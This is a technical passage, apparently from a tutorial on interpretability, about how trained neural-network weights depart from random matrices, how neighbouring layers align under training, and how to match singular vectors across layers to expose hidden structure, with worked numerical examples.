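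Subtracting the starting matrix from the trained one revealed the change. The difference was mostly noise-like, but the vectors with its largest gains clearly departed from the bell curve. If the starting weights were saved, it is probably better to examine this difference before the trained matrix itself.

### Transformers depart from noise at both ends

*Small Singular Values Matter*, a later paper from the same research group, applied the tests to BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. In all three models, query matrices departed further from the random prediction than attention-output matrices, which stayed close to it. Depth also made a difference in Pythia, where the twentieth layer had many more large outliers than the second.

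An outlier could in principle have nothing to do with the data. To test this, the researchers collected the activations entering each layer and found the directions in which they vary most. They then measured the overlap between each input direction of the weight matrix and the closest of these. In one BERT layer with 768 incoming coordinates, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for input directions whose singular values fell outside the Marchenko–Pastur range, and was much lower for those inside it. A random direction's best overlap with 768 unrelated ones would be about 0.1.

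Some of the matching directions had unusually small gains. These were mostly in the transformer's feedforward blocks, which process each position separately. A block expands the activations with an up-projection matrix and later contracts them with a down-projection matrix. Because neither matrix is square, all their gains start well above zero, and training can weaken a direction relative to the rest by reducing its gain. In Pythia, the overlaps for directions with large gains appeared within the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, but those for directions with small gains appeared much later.

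To see whether the model needs these directions, the researchers sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size, set one group to zero in all matrices of one type, and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity sharply for every type of matrix. For query, key and value matrices, the increase shrank steadily as the removed values got smaller. But for the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle. The common compression method of keeping only a matrix's largest components would therefore discard some of the more useful components of these projections first.

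The researchers also tested whether small singular values matter more after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. They removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from all of BERT's matrices except the embeddings. Accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs when they did this before fine-tuning the model to answer yes-or-no questions, but dropped sharply when they did it afterward. They conclude that fine-tuning works largely through these small values. This seems too strong, because in the first case the model could repair the damage during fine-tuning. The experiment does show that removing small singular values from a finished model is risky.

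### A random spectrum can belong to an essential matrix

A random-matrix test can't show that a matrix is useless, even if the matrix looks like noise, as the attention-output matrices do. Suppose the network relies on a middle matrix W that has exactly the singular values of noise. If we multiply W by a random rotation on each side and leave the neighbouring matrices unchanged, the layer will read from and write to the wrong directions, and the network will almost certainly fail. But rotations don't change singular values, so every test on the spectrum gives the same result before and after.

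Tests on the singular vectors can miss a useful direction because, in an arbitrary hidden basis, its entries follow a bell curve just as a random direction's do. These tests can detect that training has changed a matrix, but they don't measure how much the network depends on that change.

*Small Singular Values Matter* describes an experiment with two image classifiers, each with four middle layers. The researchers trained one fully. In the other, they froze the first two weight matrices at their random starting values and trained only the rest. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one 46%. The researchers then removed singular values making up 80% of the total from the first two matrices of each network. The fully trained network still reached 50%, while the partly frozen one fell to chance accuracy.

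The random matrices were harder to compress than the trained ones, probably because training had concentrated the useful signal in a few strong directions. The random matrices were frozen, so the layers above them had to work with their outputs and came to depend on small details spread over many components.

### Transformers whose middle stays random

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze every layer between a transformer's input and output at its random initial values. They trained only the embeddings, which turn each input symbol and its position into a list of numbers, and the readout, which turns the final activations into scores. Their two-layer transformers with 1,024 hidden coordinates had about 25.2 million frozen parameters. For modular addition, they trained another 203,776 parameters, or 0.8% of the total.

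They tried four tasks:

- adding two numbers modulo 199, a larger version of the clock task;
- finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence;
- adding two ten-digit decimal numbers;
- deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

The table gives the median test accuracy over ten random starts.

| Task | Random middle, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random middle, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
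|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Marker lookup | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

With 1,024 coordinates, a network with random middle layers did as well as a fully trained one on every task. (Zhong and Andreas attribute the fully trained network's 92.3% on parentheses to poorly chosen training settings.) With only 16 coordinates, the network with random middle layers did much worse on modular addition, while the fully trained one still reached 97.2%.

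On modular addition, training the symbol embeddings and the readout together gave 100% accuracy on new sums. Training only the readout gave 0.4%, about the rate for guessing among 199 answers, and training only the embeddings gave 1.2%.

The networks also used recognisable methods. The learned embeddings for modular addition formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks, and Zhong and Andreas judge the procedure similar to the Clock algorithm in the running example. On the lookup task, one attention head connected each value to its marker and a second connected the query to the right value. Researchers find the same pattern in trained language models when the models copy from earlier text.

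Zhong and Andreas explain these results with an idea they call subspace selection. A wide random network computes many different functions, depending on which directions its inputs occupy. Training the embeddings places the inputs in a few directions where the random layers already compute something close to what the task needs, and the readout translates the result. In the modular-addition network with random layers, ten directions accounted for 63.6% of the variation in activations after the first layer, compared with 21.5% in the fully trained network. The ten most variable hidden units in the random network accounted for only 3.3%. The computation was therefore concentrated in a few directions but spread across nearly all the units, so inspecting units one at a time would not have revealed it.

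The middle matrices in these networks look random because the researchers drew them at random, without reference to addition or parentheses. No analysis of those matrices alone could therefore reveal which task the network performs. The algorithm exists only in the combination of embeddings, random layers and readout. Zhong and Andreas warn that this may limit attempts to understand a model by inspecting its parameters without looking at its behaviour on real data.

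The method performs poorly on tasks that need many directions or a lot of stored information. When memorising arbitrary facts, transformers with 128 coordinates and random middle layers learned 4.5% of the examples, while fully trained ones learned 80.5%. The random transformers stored 0.41 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 2.88 for the fully trained ones, so the gap isn't only due to fewer trainable parameters. When the task was to imitate another small transformer, errors rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 32.

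Models with random middle layers also did poorly on language. On simple children's stories, one with 512 coordinates and about 10 million trainable parameters reached a loss of 2.64, roughly the same as a fully trained model with 32 coordinates and 0.7 million parameters, and well above the 1.35 that full training achieved. The random model wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense. It therefore seems unlikely that a large language model works mainly by choosing good inputs for layers that training left random. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training refines these random mechanisms or builds different ones.

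*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) considers a transformer whose embedding, attention and decoding weights are all random, so even the ends of the network are untrained. It proves that a suitable prompt can still make the network reproduce a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a classical method that predicts a value by averaging known examples, with more weight on the nearer ones. The prompt then contains all the information about the task.

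### Random draws from a learned distribution

So far, the random part of a matrix has been separate from the learned part, either as a bulk with outliers added or as a frozen middle between trained ends. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2024) propose in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* that the two can be mixed in every weight. In their rainbow model, each hidden unit's incoming weights are drawn at random from a distribution learned during training.

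The simplest version uses a bell-curve distribution centred on zero. It is then enough to know the covariance matrix C, which records how much the weights vary along each input direction and how those variations are related. A layer's weight matrix is

W = G C^(1/2),

where the entries of G are independent bell-curve noise. If C is the identity, W is an ordinary random starting matrix. Training changes C so that the layer amplifies some input directions and suppresses others.

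This formula implies that only the input side of the matrix carries learned structure. Rotating the rows of G gives an equally likely draw, so W's output directions are completely random, even for the components with the largest gains. The input directions reflect C, which fits the language-model results above, where input directions with outlying gains matched the main directions of the incoming activations. Guth and colleagues likewise find that the main directions of the activations approximate those of the learned covariances well.

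The model also predicts that the activations of two separately trained networks should differ by roughly a rotation. If both networks have many units drawn from the same distribution, their individual units will differ, but the inner product between the activations for two inputs will be nearly the same in both. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the inner product is an average over all the units. Lists of activations that share all their inner products can differ only by a rotation.

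Guth and colleagues find that rotation by solving what statisticians call the orthogonal Procrustes problem. They multiply each activation vector from one network by the transpose of the matching vector from the other, average the products over the inputs, decompose the resulting matrix as U S Vᵀ and take U Vᵀ. Suppose that two inputs produce the activations (2, 0) and (0, 1) in network A, and (1.6, 1.2) and (−0.6, 0.8) in network B. The individual units disagree, but in both networks the two vectors are perpendicular and have lengths 2 and 1. The products, summed instead of averaged because the scale makes no difference, give

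```
| 3.2   2.4 |     | 4  0 |   |  0.8  0.6 |
| -0.6  0.8 |  =  | 0  1 | × | -0.6  0.8 |
```

Here U is the identity, so the rotation is the last matrix. It takes (1.6, 1.2) to (2, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1), so the two networks now match exactly.

The next layer's weights must also rotate. A unit that takes input only from the first coordinate of network A's hidden layer has incoming weights (1, 0), and its counterpart in network B has (0.8, 0.6). If the weights in network A vary only along the first coordinate, with variance 1, their covariance matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). In network B, the corresponding matrix has rows (0.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36). If we compared these matrices directly, we would think the networks had learned different things. The matrices match only after we rotate one hidden layer to align with the other.

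This is consistent with the earlier result that a ReLU allows only reordering and rescaling, because that result concerns changes to a single network that leave its output exactly the same. Here the two networks have different units, and the rotation relates their activations after the nonlinearity. The match is also only approximate at any finite width.

Guth and colleagues tested the model on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. They trained networks from different random starts, then rotated their hidden layers to align them. The activations and weight covariances matched more closely in wider networks. The covariances were approximately low-rank, and keeping only the main directions of the weights did not reduce accuracy.

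A stricter test discards the trained weights and keeps only their covariances. Guth and colleagues took networks trained to classify the same ten-class photographs as before and drew new weights for them from the bell-curve model. The new networks were about as accurate as the trained ones if they were wide enough. The researchers also report that gradient descent changed the covariances while nearly preserving the underlying random numbers G. In this setting, the covariances contain what the network has learned, and the remaining detail in the weights comes almost entirely from the random initialization.

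The stricter test worked for a restricted design called a learned scattering network. Its filters across the image are fixed wavelets (short wave-like patterns), and training sets only the weights that combine channels. Guth and colleagues say the bell-curve version of the model appears too restrictive to describe all trained networks. The model also doesn't explain how training arrives at a particular covariance.

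Networks that learn exact algorithms are a likely exception. In the network that Nguyen trained to multiply modulo 113, 496 of the 512 hidden units had over 85% of their energy at a single frequency. If the units' weights had been drawn from a single Gaussian distribution over four equally strong frequencies, we would expect only about 7 such units, because most would mix several frequencies. A covariance matrix shows which frequencies the layer uses, but not that each unit specialises in one of them.

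## Do neighbouring layers line up with one another after training?

Each layer has to read from directions that the previous layer writes to, however scrambled the hidden basis is. Layer alignment is the stronger property that the direction one matrix writes most strongly is also the one the next matrix reads most strongly, and likewise for the second strongest and the rest. In networks without nonlinearities, training provably produces alignment under certain conditions. In ordinary nonlinear networks, researchers have found only a little of it, mostly in the few directions with the largest gains.

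### A quantity that training conserves

Take any two neighbouring matrices, W₁ and then W₂, in a network with no nonlinearities. The loss depends on them only through their product W₂W₁. If H is the gradient of the loss with respect to that product, the chain rule gives the gradient W₂^T H for W₁ and H W₁^T for W₂. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, the two matrices change over time t as

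dW₁/dt = −W₂^T H and dW₂/dt = −H W₁^T.

Multiply the first equation on the right by W₁^T and the second on the left by W₂^T. Both right-hand sides become −W₂^T H W₁^T, so

W₂^T (dW₂/dt) = (dW₁/dt) W₁^T.

Adding each side to its own transpose gives the rate of change of W₂^T W₂ on the left and of W₁W₁^T on the right. The two rates are equal, so the difference

Δ = W₂^T W₂ − W₁W₁^T

stays constant throughout training, as in the earlier example with two hidden units. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, give a short derivation along these lines and credit the law to earlier work by Arora and colleagues and by Du and colleagues.

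We call Δ the imbalance between the two layers. Its diagonal entries compare the total squared weight leaving each hidden unit with the total squared weight entering it. Its off-diagonal entries compare the inner product of two units' outgoing weights with the inner product of their incoming weights.

Real training takes finite steps. Putting one step of size η into the definition of Δ cancels every term proportional to η and leaves a change of

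η² (W₁H^T H W₁^T − W₂^T H H^T W₂).

Halving the step size therefore quarters the change per step. Training then needs about twice as many steps, so the total drift roughly halves.

### Balanced layers share their directions

Suppose the imbalance is zero, so that W₂^T W₂ = W₁W₁^T. Writing each matrix as its singular value decomposition turns this into

V₂ S₂² V₂^T = U₁ S₁² U₁^T.

Both sides are eigendecompositions of the same symmetric matrix. Their eigenvalues must match, so the two layers have the same gains. If no two of those gains are equal, the eigenvectors must also match up to sign, so the output directions of W₁ are the input directions of W₂, in the same order. Where several gains are equal, only the space spanned by their directions has to match. In the product W₂W₁, the shared directions cancel, leaving U₂ S² V₁^T. If all L matrices in a linear network are balanced this way, each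 gain of the end-to-end map is the L-th power of a gain that every layer shares.

Neighbouring layers can align perfectly even when the middle matrix is unreadable. The three-matrix example from earlier is balanced, and W₁W₁^T and W₂^T W₂ both have rows (2.92, 1.44) and (1.44, 2.08), but the entries of its middle matrix look messy. Rotating the hidden basis turns one layer's output directions and the next layer's input directions together, so it doesn't change how well they align.

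Alignment is a weaker condition than balance. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call two layers aligned if they share a set of hidden directions, regardless of the gains along them. By this definition, diag(2, 1) followed by diag(1, 3) is aligned, even though the first layer has its largest gain along the direction where the second has its smallest.

### A clean product from layers that do not line up

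A network can compute something simple without alignment. Consider this pair:

```
W₁ = | 2  1 |    W₂ = | 2  -2 |    W₂W₁ = | 4  0 |
     | 0  1 |         | 0   1 |           | 0  1 |
```

The product multiplies the first input by 4 and copies the second. The direction that W₁ writes most strongly is the leading eigenvector of W₁W₁^T, which has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1). It points 13 degrees above the first axis. The direction that W₂ reads most strongly is the leading eigenvector of W₂^T W₂, which has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 5). It points 49 degrees below the first axis. The two directions are about 62 degrees apart, so their overlap, the cosine of that angle, is only 0.47.

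W₁ sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), so the second input leaks into the first hidden unit. The product stays clean because the first output of W₂ is twice the first hidden unit minus twice the second, which cancels the leak. Two copies of diag(2, 1) would give the same product without any leak.

Cancellation requires larger weights. The squared entries of W₁ sum to 6 and those of W₂ to 9, for a total of 15, compared with 10 for the two copies of diag(2, 1). Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that a balanced and aligned pair has the smallest possible total for any two-layer linear network with a fixed product. Weight decay penalises this total, so it favours aligned layers.

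A change of hidden basis turns the aligned pair into this one. If G is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then W₁ = G diag(2, 1) and W₂ = diag(2, 1) G^-1. G can destroy alignment because it shears the hidden coordinates instead of rotating them. Gradient flow does not undo the shear, because the loss is already at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

### What reduces the imbalance

The simplest way to end training with little imbalance is to start with little. If no gain exceeds 0.01 at the start, no gain of Δ exceeds 0.0001, and gradient flow keeps it that way. Suppose training then raises each layer's gains to about 2 and 1, whose squares are 4 and 1. The squared gains of the two layers differ by at most 0.0001, and standard bounds on eigenvectors imply that the matching directions are within about 0.002 degrees of each other.

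Common starting weights are much larger. A square random matrix with the scaling described earlier has a largest gain of about 2, so the imbalance can have gains of up to about 4, as large as the square of a learned gain of 2. The law therefore doesn't guarantee any alignment for a component with that gain. But if one learned component reaches a gain of 10 while the others stay near or below 2, its directions in the two layers must agree to within about 2.5 degrees. In a linear network with ordinary starting weights, we should expect the few strongest directions to align, but the law guarantees little about the rest.

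Weight decay removes the imbalance over time. It adds −λW to the rate of change of each matrix W, and repeating the derivation with this term gives

dΔ/dt = −2λΔ.

The imbalance therefore shrinks exponentially, by a factor of 100 in a time of about 2.3/λ. The end point does not depend on the step size. At that point the loss gradient and the decay cancel, so H W₁^T = −λW₂ and W₂^T H = −λW₁. Multiplying the first equation by W₂^T on the left and the second by W₁^T on the right gives λW₂^T W₂ = λW₁W₁^T, so the layers are exactly balanced. Neither result carries over to AdamW, because it rescales the gradient separately for each weight.

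Large steps also reduce the imbalance. Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, study step sizes η too large for gradient descent to settle. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the sharpness of the loss there, meaning its largest curvature in any direction, is below 2/η. Training is at the "edge of stability" when the sharpness hovers around this limit.

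Their simplest example has two layers with one weight each, a and b, trained to make ab equal 5 by minimising ½(ab − 5)². With an error of r = ab − 5, one step of gradient descent changes the imbalance from b² − a² to

(1 − η²r²)(b² − a²).

The imbalance therefore shrinks on every step where the error is nonzero, as long as ηr is not too large. With small steps, the error vanishes before the imbalance shrinks much.

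With larger steps, the sharpness determines where training can stop. At a minimum it equals a² + b², which is 26 for weights of 5 and 1 but only 10 when both are √5. The balanced minimum is the flattest. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so training can't settle at the minimum with weights 5 and 1, but it can stop at one that is only partly balanced. With η just above 0.2, it can't settle even at the balanced minimum, so the weights keep oscillating around it. The error never stays at zero, and the imbalance shrinks to zero.

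Ghosh and colleagues prove a similar result for deeper linear networks trained to reproduce a matrix. For a target gain m and L layers, the result applies to step sizes between 2/S and 2.83/S, where S = L m^(2−2/L) is the sharpness contributed by that gain at the balanced minimum. For the gain of 8 in the three-matrix example, S is 48 and the range is about 0.042 to 0.059. Their proof assumes that the layers already share their directions, so it shows how large steps equalise gains but not how the layers come to share directions.

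### Learning one direction at a time

In a balanced linear network, theorists can follow each gain of the end-to-end map separately. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, restate a formula that Arora and colleagues derived in 2019, and credit Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014) with the first exact solutions of this kind. If the network learns to reproduce a matrix under squared error and its directions already match the target's, a gain s with target m grows as

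ds/dt = L s^(2−2/L) (m − s).

The factor s^(2−2/L) makes growth very slow while s is small, and (m − s) makes it faster for larger targets. In the three-matrix example, every layer starts with gains of 0.1, so both end-to-end gains start at 0.001. The gain with target 8 reaches half its target at about t = 1.2, and the gain with target 1 at about t = 9.1. For most of the time in between, the loss (half the total squared error) stays near 0.5 because the network has learned one direction and made almost no progress on the other. The loss then falls quickly. Ji and Telgarsky note that Saxe and colleagues observed the same long plateau and rapid drop, which also occur in nonlinear networks.

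Ji and Telgarsky proved that alignment can arise without a balanced start. They studied linear networks with a single output, trained to classify points from two classes that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. Under a loss such as the logistic loss, the network can always improve slightly by making its output larger, so its weights grow without limit.

Taking the trace of the conservation law shows that the difference in total squared weight between any two layers is constant, so if one layer grows without limit, they all do. As the weights grow, the fixed imbalance between layers becomes negligible. The last matrix has a single row and therefore rank one, and near-balance makes the layers below it approach rank one too. In the limit, each matrix divided by its Frobenius norm becomes a single singular component, and the overlap between one layer's output direction and the next layer's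 input direction approaches 1. The squared weight outside each matrix's leading component never exceeds a constant set by the starting weights.

For the logistic loss, the first layer's leading input direction also converges to the maximum-margin direction, which separates the two classes by the widest gap. This result applies only when the starting loss is no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero, and the alignment becomes exact only after infinite training. The result also describes a network that uses one hidden direction per layer, which is far simpler than a network that adds numbers on several circles.

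With several outputs, alignment depends more on the data. Aligned layers can keep their hidden directions fixed only on certain tasks, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues identify. Let X hold the training inputs as columns and Y the targets. For square linear networks of at least three layers trained under squared error, the condition is that some rotations U and V make both U^T Y X^T V and V^T X X^T V diagonal. The second matrix describes how the inputs vary. If the targets are an exact linear function of the inputs and the inputs vary by different amounts in every direction, the input directions of that function must match the directions in which the inputs vary independently. This condition always holds when a network learns to reproduce its inputs.

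This theorem is compatible with the conservation law, under which balanced layers stay balanced, and so aligned, on any task. Radhakrishnan and colleagues require the hidden directions to stay fixed, whereas under gradient flow two balanced layers can remain aligned while their shared directions turn together.

They also prove that alignment cannot occur in linear networks with constrained layers, including convolutional ones, when there are many training examples compared with the number of free parameters in a layer. For example, a 3 by 3 filter applied to a single-channel 32 by 32 image acts as a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix determined by only nine numbers, so training can't set the matrix's singular vectors freely.

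### Measurements in nonlinear networks

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, measured alignment in four kinds of network:

- VGG-16, a convolutional network, classifying small photographs;
- a UNet, another convolutional design, generating images of handwritten digits;
- an LSTM, a recurrent network, transcribing speech;
- a 12-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text.

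They ranked each matrix's singular components by gain. At each rank, they took the absolute cosine between one matrix's output direction and the next matrix's input direction, then averaged the first ten values to get a summary score. A score of 1 would mean the leading directions align perfectly. Unrelated directions would score about 0.03 on average, given the transformer's width of 768 coordinates.

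Neighbouring layers aligned only weakly in all four networks. A small amount of alignment appeared in the leading ranks soon after training began and then became more diffuse. Yunis and colleagues present these results as plots and don't give a typical value for the alignment. They conclude that the linear theory does not fully capture how these networks train. The effective rank of nearly every matrix, which measures how many components share its total gain, fell during training, as the linear theory would predict, but without the tight alignment the theory assumes.

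The transformer's scores formed bands across its layers, which Yunis and colleagues attribute to alignment between query and key matrices. No nonlinearity separates these matrices within a head, so the linear theory applies more directly there. Under that theory, gradient flow would conserve W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T. But each head has only 64 coordinates, so even unrelated directions overlap by about 0.10 on average. This higher random baseline could account for part of the bands.

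Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), adds experiments, including some on Pythia language models. The table combines the results of both works.

| Change | Networks | Effect on alignment between consecutive layers |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier weight decay | All four | Higher peaks, but tight only in the transformer at the heaviest setting |
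| Smaller starting weights | Fully connected image classifier | Slightly stronger |
| Random labels instead of true ones | Fully connected classifier; VGG-16 and LSTM less clearly | Appears, then fades; with true labels it persists |
| Larger model | Pythia, 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters | Higher score in the larger model, but mainly in the first rank of the layer examined |

The first two rows agree with the linear theory, at least in direction. Under the heaviest weight decay, even pairs of feedforward matrices with a nonlinearity between them aligned in the transformer. The evidence on learning rate is less clear. According to the text of the thesis, alignment was strongest at a learning rate of 0.01 and weaker at 0.001 and 0.1, but according to a figure caption for the same experiment, alignment increases with the learning rate.

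The result with random labels is the most informative, because the two networks had the same architecture and training settings, and both fitted their training data. Training on random labels also left the middle matrices with a higher effective rank. A network that memorises random labels may need many directions of similar strength, whereas real classes have shared structure that a few strong directions can represent. This seems plausible to us, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

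Yunis and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, following Nanda and colleagues. With weight decay and 30% of the possible sums as training data, the network first memorised those sums and only much later began to answer new ones correctly, which is called grokking. The embedding and the first attention matrix began to align early in training, in components near the middle when ranked by gain. These components moved up the ranking as training continued and made up the final solution. The error on new sums dropped when the matrices became low-rank. Without weight decay, on the same amount of data, none of this happened within the training budget.

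### Why the measured alignment is so weak

The conservation law mostly fails when a ReLU separates two matrices. For a single ReLU unit, multiplying each incoming weight by its gradient and adding the results gives the same total as doing this for the outgoing weights, because the ReLU's slope times its input equals its output. Under gradient flow, the sum of the unit's squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights (counting its added constant as an incoming weight) therefore stays constant. These differences are the diagonal entries of Δ, and the other entries can change. For 512 hidden units, the linear law fixes 131,328 numbers, while the ReLU version fixes only 512. The ReLU version relates the sizes of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights but does not link the directions of neighbouring matrices. Smoother nonlinearities such as GELU, which many transformers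 use, don't satisfy even this version exactly.

Most of the other conditions in the theory also fail in practice. Ordinary starting weights are not small, and the Adam family of optimisers doesn't follow the plain gradient. Residual connections make "next layer" less clear, because a matrix that writes to a transformer's residual stream may be sending information to a much later layer. Yunis compared only matrices that feed directly into each other, and acknowledged that this could miss other interactions.

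The score can understate agreement because it compares only singular vectors of the same rank. The earlier pair diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 3) would score zero, although the two matrices share both directions. Yunis also compared vectors of different ranks in one image classifier and found little agreement, which suggests that ordering is not the main problem. Nearly equal gains could also lower the score, because a small change in the weights can then rotate the singular vectors within the plane they span. If two layers share a plane but their vectors are 45 degrees apart within it, each matched pair has an overlap of only 0.71.

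For the convolutional networks, Yunis compared each layer's output directions with only the central position of the next layer's filters, partly because the edges aligned less well. This choice favours higher scores, so it is unlikely to explain why the scores were weak.

We think the evidence supports partial alignment in the strongest directions. We would also expect this from the linear law when a few gains grow well beyond the imbalance left from initialization. But the law can't fully explain alignment in nonlinear networks, because alignment faded under random labels and labels don't appear in the law.

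### Alignment that needs no training

Some alignment appears before training if we compare long products of matrices instead of neighbouring matrices. Haas and colleagues study the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which a network's outputs change with its inputs. In a ReLU network, each unit either passes or blocks its signal for a given input, so the Jacobian is the product of the weight matrices with the blocked units' rows set to zero.

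They prove that in a product of many random matrices of this kind, the ratio between each leading gain and the next grows exponentially with depth. When the leading gain of the later layers is far larger than the rest, those layers send almost every input close to their own leading output direction, whatever moderate changes the earlier layers make. The leading output direction of the whole product therefore nearly aligns with that of the later layers. For example, if the later layers multiply to diag(2, 1) and the earlier ones to the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the two directions are about 15 degrees apart. If the later layers multiply to diag(100, 1) instead, the angle is about 0.3 degrees.

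Haas and colleagues tested this on random linear networks with 128 units per layer and no blocked units. They compared the output directions of the whole product with those of its second half, using a correlation that is high when each direction matches the direction of the same or similar rank in the other set. The correlation was 0.26 for 2 layers, 0.49 for 10 and 0.84 for 20. They also trained a 10-layer network on handwritten digits with a fixed, random half of its units blocked. Training strengthened the alignment and extended it to shorter products of the later layers.

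These results are consistent with the weak alignment between neighbouring matrices, because independent random matrices align with each other only by chance, however many of them we multiply. At 20 layers, depth alone could produce a correlation of 0.84 between a network's partial and full products, so that correlation is not by itself evidence of learning. The right random baseline is an untrained network of the same depth and width.

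## How do you match singular vectors across layers to expose the structure?

Rewriting a scrambled matrix in directions taken from the matrices on either side of it can make its structure visible. The singular value decomposition gives the directions one matrix writes to a hidden layer and the directions the next matrix reads from it. The method applies to linear segments, which are runs of matrices with no nonlinearity between them. It finds clean pairs of singular vectors only where neighbouring layers are at least partly aligned, which training doesn't guarantee.

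### The procedure

1. Mark the linear segment. In a transformer, the value and output matrices of one attention head form a segment, and so do its query and key matrices if the model has no rotary position embedding. The path from one head's output through the residual stream to a later head's input is also linear, apart from normalisation.
2. Multiply the matrices of the segment together and inspect the product. The hidden bases inside the segment cancel, so the product may already be readable if we know what its inputs and outputs stand for.
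3. Decompose each matrix separately as Wᵢ = Uᵢ Sᵢ Vᵢ^T.
4. For each neighbouring pair, compute the overlap matrix V₂^T U₁. Its entry in row j and column k is the cosine of the angle between the j-th input direction of the second matrix and the k-th output direction of the first.
5. Multiply the overlap matrix by the gains on both sides, which gives S₂ V₂^T U₁ S₁.
6. Compare the largest entries with a random baseline.
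7. Remove a matched component from one matrix, run the network and measure the change. Then do the same with an unmatched component of similar gain.

The fifth step follows from writing out the product:

W₂W₁ = U₂ (S₂ V₂^T U₁ S₁) V₁^T.

The part in brackets is the product of the two matrices, written in the input directions of the first and the output directions of the second. Each entry measures how much one component of W₁ passes on to one component of W₂. The weighting shows when two directions contribute little because their gains are small, which can happen even if they overlap almost perfectly.

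### Recovering the three-matrix example

The matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ from earlier multiply to diag(8, 1), although W₂ looks disordered. Their singular value decompositions are:

| Matrix | Input directions | Gains | Output directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) |
| W₂ | (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) | 2 and 1 | (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) |
| W₃ | (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) | 2 and 1 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

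The output directions of each matrix are the input directions of the next, in the same order. Both overlap matrices are therefore the identity, and both weighted overlap matrices are diag(4, 1).

We can now realign each matrix with directions taken from its neighbours. For W₁, this means multiplying on the left by V₂^T:

```
|  0.8  0.6 |   | 1.6  -0.6 |     | 2  0 |
| -0.6  0.8 | × | 1.2   0.8 |  =  | 0  1 |
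```

For W₂, we use the output directions of W₁ and the input directions of W₃, and V₃^T W₂ U₁ is again diag(2, 1). For W₃, the product W₃U₂ is also diag(2, 1).

A diagonal picture is evidence of structure only because these directions come from other matrices. Every matrix, including pure noise, becomes diagonal when we write it in its own singular vectors, but noise would almost certainly not become diagonal in its neighbours' directions.

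We can confirm the match by subtracting the component with gain 2 from W₂, which leaves a matrix with rows (0.48, −0.64) and (−0.36, 0.48). The whole network now computes diag(0, 1), so it ignores its first input and still copies its second, as we would expect if the matched components form a separate path for each input.

The procedure gives a very different result for the earlier pair of matrices that multiply to diag(4, 1) without being aligned. Their weighted overlap matrix, up to signs, is

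```
| 3.15  -2.25 |
| 1.38   0.28 |
```

Both components of the first matrix feed both components of the second, so there are no separate paths to find. It therefore makes sense to multiply the segment's matrices together before trying to match singular vectors, because the product shows what the segment computes whether or not the vectors match across layers.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

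Two unrelated directions in n dimensions have an average absolute overlap of about √(2/(πn)), which is 0.07 for 128 dimensions. But the overlap matrix of two 128 by 128 matrices has 16,384 entries, and even if both matrices are random, the largest entry is typically about 0.35 and exceeds 0.4 about one time in twenty.

The right baseline therefore depends on how we chose the pair. In 128 dimensions, a random pair picked in advance has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of an overlap of at least 0.3, but the full table should contain about nine such entries by chance. The next table gives the baselines for random directions at several widths.

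| Width | Average pair | Best partner for one given direction | Best of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 128 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 768 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 4,096 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

We can get a similar baseline for a particular pair of trained matrices by repeatedly inserting a new random rotation between them and recomputing the overlaps. Each rotation keeps all the gains but destroys any match between the singular vectors.

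In a transformer's residual stream, this baseline is probably too low. Adam tends to produce a few coordinates with extreme values, and two heads that both use such a coordinate will overlap even if neither depends on the other. One way to correct for this is to measure the overlaps between what a later layer writes and what an earlier layer reads. Information can't flow from the later layer to the earlier one within a single pass, so these overlaps reflect only the general properties of the stream.

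### Signs, order and nearly equal gains

The signs of singular vectors are arbitrary, because flipping a component's input and output directions together leaves the matrix unchanged. One program may return (0.8, 0.6) as the leading output direction of W₁ and another may return (−0.8, −0.6). An overlap of −1 is therefore as good a match as an overlap of 1. The simplest approach is to match by absolute value, then flip both directions of any component whose sign is inconvenient.

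Matched components may also have different positions in the singular value ordering, as in the earlier pair diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 3). The large entries of the overlap matrix then lie off the diagonal. The Hungarian algorithm will find them, since it computes the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. Because it selects large entries, it has to be applied to the random baseline too.

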